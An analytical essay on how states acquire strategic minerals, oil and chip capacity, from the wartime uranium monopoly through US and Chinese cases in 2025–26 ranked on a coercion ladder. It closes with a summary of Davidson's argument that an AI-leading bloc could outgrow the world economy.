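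In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, written in December 1945, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. Later writers often report this as 97 per cent of the world's uranium, which is a much stronger claim. For large low-grade deposits that might be worth developing if cost did not matter, Groves put the Trust's share at only 35 per cent, with the other 65 per cent in Russia and Argentina. He also thought complete control was impossible.

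The Trust's aim was nevertheless "exclusive control of all deposits", as Groves told the American, British and Canadian officials who supervised it. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* records that they reaffirmed this policy, at least until other powers could give adequate assurances. Groves hoped to exhaust the Congo's deposits within ten years, partly to leave nothing for anyone else, whereas a buyer that expects to depend on a mine for a long time would normally want it to last.

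### Who agreed to the uranium deals

Union Minière bargained quite effectively. It insisted on a clause tying the price to gold, and because American law forbade such clauses, the United States instead paid a 15 per cent premium on its share. A company acting under duress would probably not have obtained that premium. The Belgian public did not know the terms because the agreement was a military secret. When a Communist senator later asked where the Congo's uranium was going, Spaak, by then prime minister, said only that Belgium had made it available to the Allies during the war and that the arrangement was still in force (Time's *Atomic Age Pure Science*). By 1951 Belgium was pressing for assurances that its own interests and the Congo's were safe, according to the U.S. State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom*.

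The Congolese could not vote and had no say over the mine or the price. In December 1941 soldiers shot dead dozens of striking Union Minière workers in Elisabethville, the company's base in the Congo. The uranium contracts look voluntary if the parties are Washington, London and Brussels, but much less so if the uranium belonged to the people who lived above it and dug it out.

In the summer of 1945, the two powers behind the Trust asked Sweden, which had large low-grade uranium deposits, to promise not to export any uranium without their consent. Sweden refused. It offered to control exports under its own law but was reluctant to bind itself to the two powers for years. Johnson (1945), the American minister in Stockholm, recorded in *Memorandum by the Minister in Sweden (Johnson)* the Swedish foreign minister's comment that the powers' draft "went a long way". The Soviet Union was not named,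 though both men understood that it was the concern.

Three years later, American officials wondered whether the United States might need Swedish uranium itself. Ambassador Matthews replied in *The Ambassador in Sweden (Matthews) to the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* that Sweden would sell only if it gave up its neutrality. He had long urged them to withhold military equipment until Sweden moved closer to the West. If the need for uranium was urgent, he wrote, the United States would have to take "very drastic action" to change Swedish policy, but he hoped the need was not urgent.

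That pressure belongs on the third rung of the ladder, where a patron ties a deal to security. Washington also tried until 1953 to keep nuclear materials, know-how and advanced equipment from Sweden, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin*. But Sweden kept its uranium and stayed neutral. Its refusal is some of the best evidence that the Trust's offers could be turned down, at least by a functioning state with other options.

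Travancore, a princely state in southern India, had beach sands rich in monazite, an ore of thorium. By late 1945 Britain had full control of Travancore's monazite exports. Early in 1947, as British rule was ending, Travancore secretly agreed to send Britain 9,000 tons over three years, and Britain promised to encourage a company to build a processing plant there (ORF). Jawaharlal Nehru, who led India's interim government, was so alarmed by Travancore's dealings that he proposed bombing it, according to Live History India's *When Travancore Declared Its Independence*. Travancore joined India that summer. India later banned monazite exports under its atomic energy law, as a minister told the Parliament of India (1952), and by the end of 1953 India was discussing selling processed thorium to Washington (U.S. State Department).

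The United States and Britain also disagreed over how to share the uranium. During the war all the Congolese uranium went to the United States, and U.S. State Department records show that the British worried about being left with no reserve. From spring 1946 the two countries divided new supplies equally, so Britain, which was short of dollars, did not have to outbid the United States.

Captured material supplied about 5 per cent of the Manhattan Project's uranium oxide up to the end of 1946, compared with 68 per cent from the Congo. In April 1945 an Anglo-American team removed about 1,000 tons of uranium material from a German plant in an area that the Allies had already assigned to the Soviet Union. Much of it was Belgian uranium that Germany had seized.

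### How the uranium monopoly ended

The Soviet Union was very short of uranium in 1945. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) reports that the secret police, who ran the mines, counted only 430 tons of available ore that spring. Soviet scientists then found over 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, who led the bomb project, reportedly thought this saved about a year. Larger supplies followed from mines in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet zone of Germany. At home, the secret police put prisoners to work in the mines. By 1948 the Soviet Union had enough uranium for industrial-scale production, and it tested a bomb in August 1949.

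Groves had told the Senate in late 1945 that this would probably take 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. The historian Vince Houghton blames Groves's later dismissal of Soviet capacity on an assumption that the Soviets would do everything as the Americans had. Groves had also written that Russia's own ore would probably stay out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Stalin had the ore mined without regard for those costs or for the lives of many miners.

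The historian Michael Gordin finds in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the shortage significantly slowed the Soviet project. It is hard to say by how much, because Soviet industry was also in ruins. The Trust therefore had some success, but buying up the open market can also push a determined rival towards coercion elsewhere. The Trust's monopoly gave Moscow a strong reason to hold on to the mines of Eastern Europe and to use forced labour.

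Uranium also turned out to be fairly common. People had thought it rare because hardly anyone had looked for it. According to The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre*, the United States still got over 90 per cent of its foreign supply from the Congo in 1947, and about three-quarters of its total supply in 1951. But the US government had begun to guarantee prices and pay bonuses for discoveries, and prospectors found large deposits in the American West and Canada. South African gold mines began recovering uranium as a by-product. By the late 1950s the US government had more than it wanted and was limiting its purchases.

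### Iran and the coup of 1953

Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, taking it from the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, in which the British government held a majority. The company had paid much more in tax to Britain than in royalties to Iran. Britain considered seizing the refinery at Abadan, then the world's largest, but dropped the idea when President Truman refused to support it. Instead, Britain withdrew its technicians and threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, and Iranian exports almost stopped. Producers elsewhere made up the shortfall, so Britain and its allies did not need Iranian oil to keep their factories running.

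In August 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and the shah took much firmer control. The following year a group of foreign companies began running Iran's oil industry. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company held 40 per cent of the group and American companies held another 40 per cent. The group split profits equally with Iran, which gave the country better terms than it had before nationalisation. Iran also agreed to pay Anglo-Iranian £25m in compensation. Anand Toprani, in the reviews collected by Karam and colleagues, rejects the claim that the company received only minimal compensation.

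Historians disagree about Washington's motive for the 1953 coup in Iran. Some stress fear of a communist takeover, and others stress fear that nationalisation would spread to other oil producers. Both could be true, and the second could have applied even without an oil shortage. In Kelanic's terms the coup was a case of indirect control, because the oil remained formally Iranian under a friendlier government. Iranians lost about three years of oil income and lived under increasingly autocratic rule for a quarter of a century.

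### Why the United States did not seize the Gulf oil fields

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States because of its support for Israel in that month's war. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within three months. British intelligence concluded in December that if the crisis dragged on, the United States might seize oil fields in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi. It thought that the initial landings would need only a few brigades, but that the occupation might have to last ten years and would alienate the whole Arab world.

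The embargo ended in March 1974, but prices stayed high and American officials continued to discuss seizing foreign oil fields. In January 1975 the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, declined to rule out force in the event of "some actual strangulation of the industrialized world". That August the Congressional Research Service published a study of whether such a seizure was feasible. American forces would have had to capture the installations largely intact, guard them for years, run them without local help and protect the tankers. According to the study, success depended on light damage and on the Soviet Union staying out, and the United States could not count on either.

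Washington had a better alternative, which was to keep buying oil. Oil companies had redirected supplies, so the embargo never singled out the United States very effectively, much as Kelanic's argument about markets would predict. The country could afford the new price, and it encouraged Saudi Arabia to spend the proceeds on American arms and government bonds. It also began to build a strategic reserve. Poor oil importers, which had no bonds or weapons to sell, suffered much more.

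The United States seems to have decided against taking the oil more because of cost and risk than out of principle. The study would have been less discouraging if the wells had been harder to sabotage and the Soviet Union had been weaker.

### The six cases on the ladder

The table puts the six cases in order of the main method, using the rungs from open purchase (1) to seizure and conquest (8).

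| Case | Stronger party's position | Method and rung | Price paid | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf oil, 1973–75 | United States: strongest navy, rising imports | Open purchase (1); studied seizure (8) | About four times the old price | Oil users, especially in poor countries |
| Uranium, from 1944 | United States and Britain: victorious, allied with the main owner | Exclusive contracts (2); pressure on Sweden (3); some capture (8) | Negotiated, fairly low | Congolese miners and their country |
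| Tungsten, 1941–44 | Allies: control of the sea and Spain's oil | Open purchase (1), then oil embargo (5) | At least five times the 1940 price | Allied taxpayers; Spanish fuel users |
| Iranian oil, 1951–54 | Britain and the United States: control of shipping and markets | Boycott (5), then coup (6) | Half the profits, from 1954 | Iranians |
| Nitrates, 1879–84 | Chile: stronger than its neighbours | Conquest (8) | Nothing to the losers | Bolivia and Peru; soldiers on all sides |
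| Congo rubber, 1890s–1908 | Leopold: near-absolute local power | Seizure and forced labour (8) | Little or nothing | Congolese villagers |

The two powers that took materials outright were the weakest of the group by world standards, but both faced much weaker opponents nearby, and no stronger state stepped in to stop them. The gap in power between the two sides seems to matter more than a state's rank in the world. Where the target could refuse without disaster, as Sweden could, the stronger side mostly bargained or went without.

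### Purchases that left no story

These six cases are a poor sample because they were chosen for being well known. Historians write more about coups and massacres than about routine shipments of copper. For long periods, dominant powers have bought most of their materials through ordinary trade.

Around 1860 Britain got roughly four-fifths of its raw cotton from the American South. When the Union navy blockaded Southern ports during the Civil War, hundreds of thousands of workers in Lancashire lost their jobs. Britain had the stronger navy, and its cabinet did discuss intervening. It stayed out, and the mills bought more cotton from India and Egypt. (Enslaved people had grown the American cotton, so this was free trade only between buyer and planter.)

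In the late 1940s the United States was still buying much of its manganese, which steelmakers need, from the Soviet Union. When the Soviets cut the shipments, the United States turned to India and Africa. In 1974 Jamaica, then a leading supplier of bauxite to the United States, raised its income from the ore about sevenfold through a new levy. The aluminium companies paid, went to arbitration and gradually bought more elsewhere. Jamaica, a small island close to the United States, would have been far easier to occupy than Saudi Arabia.

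Some coercion goes uncounted, however, because covert pressure leaves few public traces. The CIA did not release documents plainly acknowledging its part in the 1953 Iranian coup until 2013. Force can also create a market in which later purchases look voluntary. A seller who remembers what happened to a neighbour may agree to a price without being threatened. The historians John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued in 1953 that Victorian Britain preferred "trade with informal control if possible" and ruled directly when necessary.

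A long run of peaceful purchases is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a dominant power will buy rather than take. Better evidence comes from cases in which the stronger buyer accepted a seller's refusal or sharp price increase, as happened with Sweden in 1945 and Jamaica in 1974. Iran in 1951 began in the same way.

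## How are states acquiring minerals and chip capacity now?

Since early 2025 the United States has pursued minerals, oil and chip factories by methods ranging from co-financing a gallium plant to a military raid. China has spent two decades acquiring mines abroad, mostly by paying for them, but it has also made threats. Governments now make many of their demands for resources in public, so it is easier to see who threatened whom than it was after the Iranian coup, when the CIA took sixty years to acknowledge its part, though the reasons for the threats are not always clear.

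### Ukraine's minerals fund

Ukraine first proposed a minerals deal in October 2024, when President Volodymyr Zelensky offered its allies a part in developing its deposits, hoping to keep their military support. In February 2025 the new American administration asked for far more. Trump spoke of $500bn worth of rare earths, and a draft agreement would have given the United States half of Ukraine's resource revenue as repayment for past aid. The draft contained no security guarantee, and Zelensky refused to sign it. Reuters then reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's army relied on. Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, denied this.

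After Trump and Zelensky quarrelled at the White House on 28 February, the United States stopped arms deliveries and intelligence sharing for about a week. It resumed both when Ukraine accepted a 30-day ceasefire proposal, so the stoppage was probably mainly about peace talks. During the stoppage, though, Zelensky announced that he was ready to sign the minerals deal.

The agreement Ukraine and the United States signed on 30 April 2025 was much better for Ukraine than the February draft. Ukraine keeps ownership of its minerals and owes nothing for past aid. It pays half the state's revenue from new mining, oil and gas licences into a joint fund, and American buyers can negotiate to buy the output at market prices. Ukraine's parliament approved the agreement with no votes against.

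The US-Ukraine investment fund is still small, with projects totalling about $70m (The Straits Times, *US-Ukraine investment fund seals first critical minerals deal*, 2026). Its first minerals deal, in October 2026, commits roughly $30m to early-stage exploration for rare earths, uranium, beryllium and zirconium. Much of the rest is going into heat and electricity supplies that Russian attacks have damaged.

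The stoppage left Ukraine worse off than the baseline of recent dealings, but it did not clearly deny Ukraine anything Washington owed it, since no treaty obliged the United States to arm Ukraine. In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, the United States did promise not to use economic coercion to gain advantages from it, but whether withholding aid breaks that promise is debatable. The deal belongs on the third rung of the ladder, hard bargaining tied to security. Ukraine did refuse a bad draft, but it could hardly have refused every version while it depended on American weapons.

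### Congo and Australia

Congolese politicians also offered the United States minerals in return for help early in 2025, when M23 rebels backed by Rwanda captured the two largest cities in eastern Congo. In December 2025 the two countries signed a partnership agreement that gives American and allied companies the first chance to bid for mining projects on a list that Congo draws up. Within a week M23 had taken another city, Uvira, though it later announced a withdrawal under American pressure.

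*Congo Praises US Partnership as Critical Minerals Race Intensifies* (Diarra, 2026) describes the partnership as priority access to over 70 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves. That figure is close to Congo's share of cobalt mining, but its share of reserves is lower. Chinese companies already own most of the large mines, and a first chance to bid on new projects does not change that.

A year later, a first cargo of Congolese copper has reached the American strategic reserve, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), and Congo has signed a concession for the railway that would carry ore west to the Atlantic. But work on the track has not begun, and nobody has raised the money for the Inga 3 dam. Officials reviewed the pact in Paris on 5 November but published no investment total or timetable, according to The Rio Times' *US and Congo Review Minerals Pact* (2026).

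In the largest transaction, a consortium with US government backing wants to buy 40 per cent of two Congolese copper and cobalt mines that belong mainly to Glencore, a Swiss company. The deal values the mines at about $9bn and does not involve buying anything from the Congolese state. In October 2026, MiningMX's *US-backed group nears completion of Glencore Congo mine deal* (2026) reported that the sale was almost done. By December due diligence had delayed it, and Peyper (2026), in *Glencore aims for March milestone in $9bn DRC copper deal*, gives March 2027 as the next target.

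Washington does not appear to have threatened Congo, and it did not start the war in the east, so the agreement would not count as coercion under Zimmerman's test, which asks whether the buyer closed off the seller's alternatives. But Congo was losing territory while it bargained, and a seller in that position accepts terms it would otherwise reject. The agreement falls between the second and third rungs. Congo was seeking still more Western mining money as recently as September (Gonzalez, 2026, *Democratic Republic of Congo courts US mining funds*), which suggests that it sees the Americans at least partly as a counterweight to China.

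The clearest example of buying access to minerals is the United States' deal with Australia. In October 2025 the two countries each promised to put at least $1bn into mining and processing projects within six months. They also promised to consider price floors, which would protect new producers if China flooded the market. One of the projects, which has Japanese as well as American partners, is a plant at an alumina refinery in Western Australia that would recover 100 tons of gallium a year. That is about a ninth of world output in 2025 and five times what American companies use.

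The Pentagon was then reviewing AUKUS, the pact under which Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines, and Australian exports faced a 10 per cent American tariff. Australia had earlier suggested using a minerals reserve to bargain over tariffs. The two governments may therefore have been considering more than minerals, but Australia wanted the investment anyway and could have sold elsewhere, so this was a subsidised purchase, the second rung.

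### American demands for Greenland

Trump has wanted Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory, since at least 2019. In January 2026 the White House said he was discussing ways to acquire it, including the use of the military. He also threatened tariffs on eight European countries until Denmark agreed to sell. VOV World (2026) reported that he dropped both threats within days, after talks with NATO's secretary general.

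Denmark, Greenland and the United States signed an agreement on 22 September. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* reaffirms Danish sovereignty and recognises the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. It lets the United States expand its existing space base and open defence areas at two more sites. Either side can propose further areas, but both must agree to them. Greenland's parliament approved the deal by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, and Denmark's approved it by 109 to none on 19 November, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026).

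The agreement addresses minerals mainly by restricting other investors. Jørgensen (2026), in *Investeringsscreeningslov på dagsordenen i november*, explains that Greenland's screening laws must limit foreign investment in sensitive sectors, including raw materials, to NATO members, NATO partners and EU countries. This excludes Chinese investors. But Greenland had already proposed a screening law in October 2025, and it had wanted American mining investment for years. The German Marshall Fund's *Sovereignty Not for Sale* predicted that it would be hard to find much that Washington had gained by its pressure.

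Minerals were probably not the main reason the United States demanded ownership of Greenland. Trump and his vice-president, JD Vance, talked mostly about missile defence, Russia and China. E&E News' *Trump* reported that the president said his plan included mineral rights, but that his energy secretary played down the prospects for rare earths there. Greenland has little infrastructure, and a mine in the Arctic can take well over a decade to open. But a 1951 treaty already gave the United States wide military access, so security needs do not fully explain the demand either.

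The threat to seize Greenland fell below any reasonable baseline because it was a threat of force against an ally. It also failed, as Denmark and Greenland refused to sell, with European support. They then negotiated a deal on the third rung. Nobody can say how much of that deal they would have accepted without the events of January. Pele Broberg, leader of the main pro-independence party, complained that the island had gained no economic benefit (Rasmussen and Jacobsen, 2026, *Greenland Parliament Ratifies Security Deal Agreed With Trump*).

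### Venezuela and its oil

In December 2025 Trump ordered a blockade of sanctioned oil tankers going to and from Venezuela, and said it would last until the country returned the oil, land and other assets he said it had stolen from the United States. He was referring to Venezuela's nationalisations of its oil industry. Dozens of people died on 3 January 2026 when American forces struck targets around Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro, whom they flew to New York to face drug-trafficking charges.

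Trump said that the United States would "run" Venezuela and that American oil companies would rebuild its industry, but his administration left most of Maduro's government in place under his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez. Trump warned in an interview that Rodríguez might fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate. Within days he announced that Venezuela would hand over 30 to 50 million barrels of oil for sale at market prices, and that the United States would control the proceeds.

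Most of that money seems to have gone back. The State Department had returned $12.11bn by November, or 98.7 per cent of the total, according to its figures in The Rio Times' *US Returned US$12.1B of Venezuelan Oil Cash* (2026). The money mainly supplied dollars to Venezuelan banks, according to 14ymedio's *El Gobierno de Trump gestionó 12.000 millones de dólares del petróleo* (2026). In June the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela's Oil Industry* had said that neither Americans nor Venezuelans could see how the money was managed, and warned that Washington might entrench a corrupt government. Pogge's objection applies here too, because those who received the money had not won an election.

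The change in who controls the oil may last longer. *US secures access for majority control of 65bbbl of Venezuelan oil* (Mishra, 2026) reports that Washington reached an agreement around the end of August for majority control of about 65 billion barrels of reserves. That is about a fifth of Venezuela's official total. A Pentagon office holds 35 per cent of the largest venture. In early December White House officials warned the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, not to disturb these contracts, according to *US Warns Venezuela Opposition on Oil Deals* (The Rio Times, 2026). A freely elected government might want to renegotiate them, so Washington now has a commercial reason to be wary of such a government.

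The raid has several rival explanations. The administration called it law enforcement. It also wanted to end Venezuela's ties with Cuba, China and Russia, and to reduce migration. The United States already produced more oil than any other country, so it was not short of fuel. But Trump demanded Venezuela's oil before the attack and talked about it at length afterwards, so it is hard to believe that the oil was incidental. Meierding's "investment" obstacle appeared at first, when the head of ExxonMobil told Trump in January that Venezuela was "uninvestable". Yet by November NABEP, an operator with American backing, was pumping about 230,000 barrels a day, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Oil Operator Eyes 250,000 Barrels* (2026).

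The blockade is on the seventh rung. The raid comes close to the eighth, but American troops did not stay to hold the oil fields. Rodríguez signed the later contracts after seeing what had happened to her predecessor, so her signature is weak evidence of consent. The fighting lasted a few hours, so a count of severe wars over oil, like Meierding's, would leave it out.

### Mining the deep seabed

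Potato-sized nodules on the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, minerals beyond national waters are the common heritage of mankind, and companies need a contract from the International Seabed Authority to mine them. The authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining. The United States has not joined the convention, and in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law.

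The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days. In January 2026 the American regulator merged the exploration and mining applications into one procedure, and the company applied again for a larger area. It has been aiming to start production in late 2027. The head of the seabed authority and the Chinese government objected that no state may authorise such mining alone. The American government holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas for a country that never gave up the right by treaty.

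This case doesn't quite fit any rung on the ladder. The United States has threatened nobody, and the seabed has no resident owner who could resist. But the convention's roughly 170 members believe they are entitled to a share of the proceeds, and they have no practical way to refuse. If they are right, this is taking without force. China has an interest in the outcome as well as a legal argument, since Chinese organisations hold more of the authority's exploration contracts than any other country's.

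### Tariffs on Taiwan, factories in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, during Trump's first term. The Biden administration later supported a larger version of the project with up to $6.6bn in grants. When Trump returned to office, he preferred tariffs to grants. He accused Taiwan of taking America's chip industry and threatened duties of up to 100 per cent on its chips. In March 2025 TSMC announced another $100bn of investment in Arizona, bringing its total there to $165bn.

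In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed to cut the general American tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent. Taiwanese companies would invest $250bn in the United States, and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250bn in credit. A company that builds an American fab can import chips free of the special semiconductor duties, up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times afterwards. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that companies that did not build in America would probably face a 100 per cent tariff.

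The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind Trump's country-wide tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling did not remove the threat of tariffs on chips, because that threat relies on a separate national security law.

TSMC might have built much of this anyway. Its largest customers are American, and some wanted a supplier outside the range of Chinese missiles. Taiwan also refused some demands. When Lutnick proposed that the United States make half of the chips it buys from Taiwan, Taiwan's vice-premier said her government would not agree. She later called a target of moving 40 per cent of the supply chain impossible. TSMC still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan. But Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons to deter China, which limited how far it could resist.

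This was a bargain made under a tariff threat, which puts it on the fourth or fifth rung. TSMC still owns the factories and will earn money from them. Washington gains from having them on US soil, where it has legal powers over them that it would lack if they were abroad.

### Nexperia

In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked a law on the supply of essential goods that let it block major decisions at Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes simple chips carmakers use by the billion. The Chinese company Wingtech had bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30bn yuan. In October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's controlling shareholder, as a director of Nexperia and put almost all of the votes on Wingtech's shares in the company under independent administration.

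The Dutch government cited poor management and a danger to Europe's supply. The court was concerned about Zhang's conflicts of interest. But court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch that summer that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape American export restrictions on Wingtech and its subsidiaries. Beijing saw this as evidence of American pressure. Each explanation could be partly right.

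China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70 per cent of the chips the company made in Europe. Within weeks some carmakers had to cut production. Beijing began to grant exemptions in November, after the truce between Trump and Xi, and the Dutch government suspended its order the same month. The embargo therefore seems to have gained China a concession, but Wingtech did not regain control because the court's measures remained in place.

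Wingtech and Nexperia are now fighting their dispute in Chinese and Dutch courts. Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan for 8bn yuan, about $1.2bn, and the court there froze 2.1bn yuan of Nexperia's assets (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). Nexperia is suing Wingtech in the Netherlands for an estimated $2bn (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face fines of up to €300m, and allowed the officials it had appointed to look for investors.

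Wingtech says those officials proposed that it keep the Chinese plants and a minority stake in everything else, which it called expropriation. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech and say they have not decided to reduce its stake. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no force in China.

A state order that removes an owner's control is a form of seizure, so this case reaches the eighth rung, even though no soldiers were involved and Wingtech still owns its shares. China's export ban was on the fifth rung. Wingtech, a Chinese company, could not refuse the order, and its revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. The Chinese government was in a stronger position than Wingtech because it could stop European car factories.

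### China's mines abroad

China acquired most of its foreign mines when few other buyers were interested. AidData, a research group at an American university, counted about $57bn of Chinese state lending for copper, cobalt, nickel, lithium and rare-earth projects between 2000 and 2021. In 2016 the Chinese company CMOC bought control of Tenke Fungurume, one of the world's richest copper and cobalt mines, from an American seller for $2.65bn. Chinese buyers also use offtake contracts, which commit a mine to sell them its future output. Until 2025 MP Materials sent most of its American rare-earth ore to China under such a contract.

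Some of the loans are repayable in minerals. Under the Sicomines agreement of 2008, Chinese state companies promised $3bn for Congolese roads and hospitals, to be repaid from the profits of a copper mine in which they held 68 per cent. In 2023 Congo's state auditor found that the companies had spent only $822m on infrastructure. Congo threatened to reopen the whole deal, and in 2024 the Chinese side raised its promise to as much as $7bn, depending on the copper price. The original terms look exploitative, but Congo had few other lenders at the time, and China had not caused that shortage.

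Host states have won several disputes with Chinese miners:

- Congo accused CMOC of understating the reserves at Tenke Fungurume, and the mine's exports stopped for about ten months. CMOC settled in 2023 for $800m plus guaranteed dividends.
- In 2025 Congo banned cobalt exports and then set quotas at less than half of the previous level. Chinese companies were the main losers, but Beijing does not appear to have retaliated.
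- Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 to force buyers to build smelters there. Chinese companies built them and now control about three-quarters of the country's nickel refining.
- Mexico cancelled a Chinese company's lithium concessions in 2023. The company took the case to international arbitration.

These were purchases on the first two rungs, and the Chinese side accepted worse terms when hosts insisted. The purchases were not always good for local people. In February 2025, a waste dam at a Chinese-owned copper mine in Zambia collapsed and spilled acid into a tributary of the country's main river.

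China has behaved differently towards the Kachin Independence Army, a rebel group in northern Myanmar that in late 2024 captured mines supplying much of the world's heavy rare earths. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese officials had threatened to stop buying the group's minerals unless it stopped attacking the town of Bhamo. Threatening to withhold trade is the fourth rung. China wanted to protect the military government and its own investments more than it wanted cheaper ore. The rebels kept fighting, perhaps because they knew Chinese refineries had few other sources.

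China has also threatened force over resources, though not recently over chip materials. The BBC reported that Vietnam stopped a Spanish company's gas drilling in the South China Sea in 2017 after China threatened to attack Vietnamese bases there. To gain chip capacity, Chinese companies have relied more on hiring engineers. In 2025 Taiwanese investigators accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to recruit staff illegally in Taiwan.

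Timing may explain China's record in mining as much as restraint does. China already owns the mines and refineries that the United States is now trying to match, so it has less reason to pressure anyone for more.

### Counting the cases

| Case | Main pressure | Rung | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | None in the open | 2 | Joint finance, including for gallium |
| United States in Congo | None known against Congo | 2–3 | Some copper delivered; mine sale unfinished |
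| China in Congo | None known | 2 | Owns most large cobalt mines |
| China in Indonesia | None known | 2 | Controls about three-quarters of nickel refining |
| Ukraine | Loss of arms and intelligence | 3 | One minerals deal, about $30m |
| Greenland | Force and tariffs, later dropped | 3 | New bases; limits on outside investors |
| Taiwan | Tariffs on chips | 4–5 | $250bn investment promise |
| China and the Kachin rebels | Loss of rare-earth trade | 4 | Rebels defied the threat in 2025 |
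| Venezuela | Blockade and raid | 7–8 | Majority control of 65bn barrels |
| Nexperia | State order and court rulings | 8, by decree | Owner still without control |
| Deep seabed | None | Off the ladder | Production planned for 2027 |

Of the eleven cases, four were purchases, four were bargains under threat and one involved military force. The other two were the Dutch intervention, which relied on legal compulsion, and the American seabed permits. Some of these labels are debatable. For example, a reader who thinks Washington exploited Congo's war would count three purchases and five bargains under threat.

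Like the historical cases, these eleven are the well-known ones, so their number doesn't show how often states use coercion. It is also a poor way to compare the United States and China, because the United States or its allies are the acquiring side in eight of the cases, and the eleven exclude the mineral embargoes China used to gain political concessions.

The threats have produced very little of what a chipmaker needs. Ukraine's fund is still paying for exploration, the Greenland deal is mostly about bases, and the most useful new source of gallium comes from the purchase in Australia. Tariff pressure on Taiwan may have brought more, if it accounts for even a small part of the new fabs in Arizona. Venezuela is stronger evidence that coercion can work. The United States used force there against a far weaker state, met only brief resistance, and within a year had majority control of more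 oil than it has in its own proven reserves.

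## Could a bloc that leads in AI get what it needs by trade alone?

The raid on Caracas gave Washington control of a great deal of oil, but a bloc much richer than everyone else might never need a raid. Tom Davidson makes this case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A country or bloc could gain such a lead by military means, but Davidson argues that the one ahead in AI might also gain it by outgrowing everyone else economically, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls the essay speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

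If he is right, a bloc could become dominant while buying all the gallium it used. But his plan also requires the bloc to keep its technology from other countries, and perhaps to stop trading with some of them.

### How a lead compounds

When two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio between their sizes stays constant. Davidson expects AGI to change this, because it would let a country turn output directly into more labour. The country could spend its income on chips and robots, whose work would bring in more income to buy more of them, so growth would speed up. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

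He illustrates the idea with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, and k is 0.0005. At first they grow by 3 and 2 per cent a year.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader's share |
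|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The follower always reaches a given level of output about 17 years after the leader. This delay leaves it further behind in output as the leader's growth speeds up, to 30 per cent a year by year 30.

The equation gives the leader infinite output a few months after year 33, so it cannot hold for that long. Limits on technology or energy would slow growth, and the follower could then catch up, unless the leader had already claimed most of the resources in space, as Davidson suggests it might. But the leader could pull far ahead before growth became absurdly fast. Davidson calculates that once output doubled every two years, a leader that began 50 per cent larger would produce over 99 per cent of the two countries' total.

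### Half of the world economy

The equation treats each country as self-contained, but countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the largest trading bloc pulls ahead rather than the largest country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. With the same k, an economy that size would fall to 3 per cent of world output in 25 years if the rest of the world formed a single bloc. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output before it can pull ahead without trading partners.

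Davidson thinks that is attainable. In the forum version of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he notes that Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If AI multiplied the American economy by eight relative to the rest, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 per cent of world output. The same calculation gives China two-thirds. Britain is a poor precedent for peaceful growth, because it took four centuries, started from a tiny share and conquered a large empire on the way. Davidson's other route looks easier, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. However, they would have to act as one bloc, and the members of Pax Silica have not promised to supply each other in a shortage.

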